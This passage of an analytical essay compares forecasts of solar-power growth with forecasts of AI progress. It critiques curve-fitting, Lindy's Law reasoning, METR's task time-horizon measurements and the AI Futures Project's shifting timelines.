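Developers' announcements can be a poor guide to how much they will build on time, as with green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects over three years and found that developers finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity they had announced for 2023.

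Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, has a similar history. In 2017 the food company Hampton Creek (later Eat Just) said it could have cultured meat on sale by the end of 2018. It made its first sale in December 2020, to a restaurant in Singapore. Of 84 public predictions about cultured meat that had come due by 2021, most of them from the industry, nine were right.

### What set solar panels apart

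Solar panels are small, identical products that factories make by the million, so manufacturers get constant practice. In the IEA guide *Solar Energy*, Philibert (2019) calls PV's scalability unique because the same technology works in systems of a few watts and plants of hundreds of megawatts. Reactors and concentrating solar plants are large construction projects, and their industries complete only a few each year.

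Solar costs had also been falling for decades, while electricity from new US nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive over roughly the same period, according to Farmer and Lafond. Cultured meat had no sales from which to calculate a trend. The solar extrapolations used counts of installed panels, while much of the optimism about hydrogen came from counts of projects that companies said they would build.

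These differences are easier to see in hindsight. Electrolysers, which make green hydrogen, are also modular factory products, but the projects still weren't built. Solar panels were already small and rapidly getting cheaper in 1975, when the US government set a price target that manufacturers missed by a factor of five. A record of fast growth wouldn't have been enough to identify solar either. Farmer and Lafond note that a forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from production data alone would have been far more optimistic than one made when they were writing.

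### Why the end of exponential growth is hard to date

A forecaster who knows that growth must slow still has to say when. Suppose that solar output follows a logistic curve,

*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the initial growth rate and *t*₀ the inflection point. Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

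*y*(*t*) ≈ *L* e^(−*kt*₀) × e^(*kt*).

Early data can therefore determine *k* and the product *L* e^(−*kt*₀), but not the ceiling *L* and the inflection date *t*₀ separately. If *L* is twice as high and *t*₀ is later by ln 2 / *k*, the early curve is the same. At 30% growth a year, *k* is 0.26 and the delay is 2.6 years. Two forecasters who fit the same early data but disagree about the ceiling by a factor of eight will therefore expect the inflection point only about eight years apart.

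Fitting a curve to later data brings a different problem, because growth may pause and then speed up again. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, found that wind and solar in many countries grow in pulses, often after a change of policy. In Australia and China, among others, growth was faster after an apparent peak than before it. A forecaster who fits a curve during a pause mistakes the pause for the inflection point and sets the ceiling too low. Global solar additions rose from 452 GW in 2024 to a record 511 GW in 2025, according to IRENA figures reported by pv magazine. If additions fall in 2026, as GlobalData expects, the fall could mark either a pause or the real inflection point.

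Jakhmola and colleagues built a model that allows for these pulses. They simulated 13,000 virtual worlds, each with 150 countries that start adopting the technology in different years and then follow a curve with one or two pulses. They cut each simulated history short and trained a machine-learning model to predict global growth from the incomplete national data. Then they gave the model real data from countries where solar or wind had already taken off.

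To test the method, they used data up to 2015 to project solar's share of electricity in 2023. The actual share was 5.3%.

| Method | Solar's share in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 12% |
| Logistic curve | 1.5% |
| Jakhmola and colleagues' model | 4.8% (middle half of projections: 3.6–6.3%) |

The exponential curve was too high by a factor of 2.3, and the logistic S-curve had the larger error, too low by a factor of 3.5. Jakhmola and colleagues warn that S-curves fitted to early data may overshoot, but this one undershot. Wagenvoort's Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), gives a general reason to expect an undershoot. Standard fitting techniques tend to estimate too low a ceiling, and the bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the full curve.

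The two works nevertheless give very different forecasts for 2050. The median projection of Jakhmola and colleagues has solar supplying 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and 20.8% in 2050, with a 90% range of 9.8% to 46.5% for 2050. The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario is higher than three-quarters of their solar projections. Their median for 2030 already looks low. If solar generation rose each year by only the 636 TWh it added in 2025, and electricity demand kept growing by a little under 3% a year, solar would supply about 16% of the world's electricity in 2030.

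Wagenvoort compiled 120 historical growth trajectories and found that technologies typically follow a lopsided S-curve. In the thesis, Wagenvoort used these regularities to forecast solar generation in 2050, with a median of about 80 petawatt-hours (PWh, thousands of TWh) and a 90% interval of 13 to 470. The world generated about 32 PWh of electricity from all sources in 2025. If that total doubles by 2050, the median solar share in Jakhmola and colleagues' projections would be about 13 PWh, at the bottom of Wagenvoort's interval.

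The top of that interval, 470 PWh, is 36 times the bottom. It is also nearly three times the world's entire energy supply in 2025, so demand would probably limit solar before it reached that level. But reaching it would take growth of only about 23% a year, less than solar's 30% growth in 2025. Reaching the median would take about 14% a year, and reaching the bottom about 6%.

### How people choose their examples

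Hoekstra's chart became famous because the projections on it were wrong. Kurzweil's solar forecasts and the nuclear projections of the 1970s are memorable for the same reason, while nobody circulates a chart of the IEA's demand projections, which were mostly right. Anyone can collect a dozen forecasts that were too high or a dozen that were too low, but neither collection would show how often forecasters miss or in which direction. Measuring that requires choosing forecasts without regard to how they turned out.

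Even a complete collection of published forecasts would be skewed toward optimism. A scientist who thinks cultured meat will never be affordable has little reason to publish a forecast, while a company raising money has a strong reason to publish one.

Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) avoids the problem of picking examples with hindsight by assessing a complete list of forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel judge all of them. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Those fields, like solar, had long records of steady improvement. However, the list can only reveal forecasts that were too optimistic, because it doesn't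 include the innovations that Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee.

The LUT study can detect errors in both directions because it compared quantities and didn't select only some of the Outlooks. But the Outlooks all came from one agency, the IEA, which carried over many of its assumptions from year to year. They are good evidence of how often the IEA underestimates solar, but much weaker evidence of how often experts in general underestimate a new technology.

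## The solar record as an argument about AI forecasts

People who expect rapid progress in AI nevertheless use the IEA's record as evidence about experts in general. The blogger Scott Alexander sets out the argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He has a stake in the debate because he co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027.

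### From solar panels to AI

Alexander agrees with a common reply to forecasts of rapid AI progress, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but he objects that forecasters tend to put the bend at the moment they are writing. He gives three examples. The United Nations kept projecting that birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. The projections on Hoekstra's chart showed solar levelling off year after year. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted an S-curve to measurements of AI ability, and the next model landed far above it.

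The best way to predict when a trend will end, he continues, is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people are left to infect, and a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of each generation of aircraft engine. AI forecasters understand some of what drives AI, such as how fast companies can build data centres, but they don't know why larger models keep getting better or whether that will stop. Alexander's default for trends nobody understands is to expect them to last about as long again as they already have. Someone who claims that AI will never reach a particular level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why the default doesn't apply.

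He wrongly attributes the solar projections to a "World Energy Organization", when they are the IEA's. He also wrongly claims that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Even leaving out the pauses in 2018 and 2025, annual additions grew by about 41% a year from 2015 to 2017, 18% a year from 2018 to 2021 and 59% a year from 2021 to 2023.

This matters to anyone who wants to extrapolate, though it doesn't justify the IEA's flat projections. A forecaster who extended the 2015–2017 growth rate would have expected the world to install about 390 GW in 2021, when it installed 160 GW. One who extended the 2018–2021 rate would have expected about 260 GW in 2024, when the world installed 593 GW. Both forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of more than two within four years, the first too high and the second too low.

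### The default rule

Alexander calls his default Lindy's Law. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same reasoning in 1993. Suppose that someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted *T* years will end within the next *t* years only if that fraction is greater than *T* / (*T* + *t*), so

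P(ends within *t* years) = 1 − *T* / (*T* + *t*) = *t* / (*T* + *t*).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before he wrote. With *T* = 7 and *t* = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% at seven years. (He says the trend should last another seven years "on average", which is true of the median. The mean of this distribution is infinite.)

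The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment and knows nothing else about the trend, and neither is true here. People start arguing about a trend once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its course. They also know that exponential growth uses up resources. If AI ability doubles every seven months, another seven years means 12 doublings, or a 4,000-fold increase. If it doubles every four months, that becomes 21 doublings, or a two-million-fold increase. If companies have to keep multiplying their spending to achieve this, the trend should become harder to sustain as it continues, whereas the rule implies that it becomes less likely to end with every year it lasts.

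The answer also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, gives a 12.5% chance that the trend ends within two years. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, gives about 55%. The rule also covers any change in a trend, including a speed-up. AI ability doubled about every seven months from 2019, but since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to four months. By one reading, the trend that Alexander extrapolates had already ended because progress sped up, whereas his opponents expected it to slow down.

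The rule would have served the IEA well in 2015. Solar had been growing for about 40 years by then, so the rule would have put the chance of growth ending within two years at about 5%. In 2024 it would have given about 4%, just before additions levelled off, at least for now. The rule is a reasonable answer to someone who says a trend will stop this year and offers no reason. The 22% depends far too much on the choice of *T* to use as a probability.

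### The Wharton S-curve

The measurements in Alexander's third example come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. For each model it then fits

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))),

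where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and has nothing to do with how long the model works. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

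METR's original paper found that an exponential curve fits the horizon well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The S-curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

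That comparison favours the S-curve. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself and compared the two curves by that same measure. On the raw scale, a 20% error on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 20% error on a two-minute horizon, so the newest models determine nearly all of the result. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point. Ge and colleagues also tested the curve on the data they had used to fit it, which they list as a limitation.

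An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5's horizon two months after that point must have a ceiling below about five hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, in December 2025, before the paper appeared.

| Model | METR's estimate published | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
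| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours, after a correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last figure is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

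Plain extrapolation was also too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR researcher in early 2026, notes that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, about half a work week, by the end of 2026.

Ge and colleagues did not present their curve as a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Even so, Alexander ranks their paper above the IEA's Outlook in his list of premature S-curves. That is harsh, because the paper was a single exploratory note, while the IEA repeated its error for nearly two decades.

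The paper's second model is a better idea than the curve that Alexander mocks. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning methods that OpenAI introduced in 2024. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new components keep arriving, and it flattens after the last one. Alexander's own example of aircraft speeds fits this pattern, since several generations of engines led to a record that nobody has broken. The estimated date for the reasoning curve's inflection, June 2026, has passed without a visible plateau. But the model still raises the right question, which is whether researchers will keep finding new methods as productive as reasoning was.

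### Gigawatts and task lengths

A gigawatt of solar panels is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 2002, and even the rival counts for 2024 (452 GW and 593 GW) are only about 30% apart. AI time horizons are a much less reliable measure. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks that January, their estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

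*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts at which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times have a systematic error. So the pace of growth is better established than the level, which helps Alexander's side.

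A harder problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Solar doesn't have this problem, because going from 10 GW to 100 GW means making ten times as many panels.

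Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on checkable tasks, but when one of the new tasks asked models to design AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

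Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, and at 80% reliability instead of 50%, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is an interesting critic because he spent years arguing that forecasters were too pessimistic about solar costs. As he acknowledges, some real requests are impossible, which weakens his comparison. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% reliability at any task length. Impossible requests could explain a good part of the gap, but probably less of his other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

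### Deployment and capability

Solar forecasters in 2002 already knew that panels could generate electricity. They had to predict how cheap panels would get and how many people would install them. Disputes about AI are mostly about whether future models will be able to do things that no current model can, and the solar record provides little evidence about that.

The solar record is more useful as evidence about how quickly society adopts a technology that already works. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*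 (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which treats AI as a technology in the same class as electricity and the internet.

Every gigawatt on Hoekstra's chart needed permits, financing and grid connections, and the total still grew far faster than the IEA projected. This is some evidence against assuming that institutions will always be slow. But Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably reply that solar was an easy case, because a solar panel feeds into an existing grid and doesn't require a hospital or a law firm to reorganise its work.

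The recent evidence on AI adoption is mixed. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

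### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Past forecasts of AI are better evidence about the reliability of AI forecasts than solar forecasts are, and there are now enough of them to examine. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50%.

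More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd reviewed 18 months of them and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. He had been more optimistic than most, and in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a harder mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. One of his mistakes, which resembles exponential growth bias, was not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

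The largest miss came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Researchers did much better in an earlier survey, from 2016. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 Asterisk article also by Alexander, compared their median dates for a list of milestones with what happened. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, mostly by small margins. From that tally alone, it would be hard to argue that AI experts lean toward caution.

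Many famous predictions about AI were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do (The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 prominent predictions, and only one of the five settled by August had come true. Neither collection chose its cases at random, since the first selects predictions that failed and the second selects ones that drew attention.

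These overshoots mostly concern AI replacing people across a whole job, while the undershoots mostly concern test scores and mathematics. Some overshoots have also been short-lived. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant eight-hour time horizons by then. GPT-5's was just over two hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later. Todd similarly found that AI company leaders' six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

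The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has revised its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it published a model that put the full automation of coding several years later than its earlier model had, partly because the group expected AI to speed up AI research less before then. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was then late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

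In November the group made a much larger change. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They estimate that progress at Anthropic is already 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate because of AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. So the assumption that led them to later dates in 2025 had itself been too cautious. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts were saying that month that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

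The main evidence behind the AI Futures Project's change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found informative, and METR notes that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders can't yet check the estimate behind the largest recent revision in AI forecasting, whereas anyone could check the IEA's projections against public counts of solar panels.
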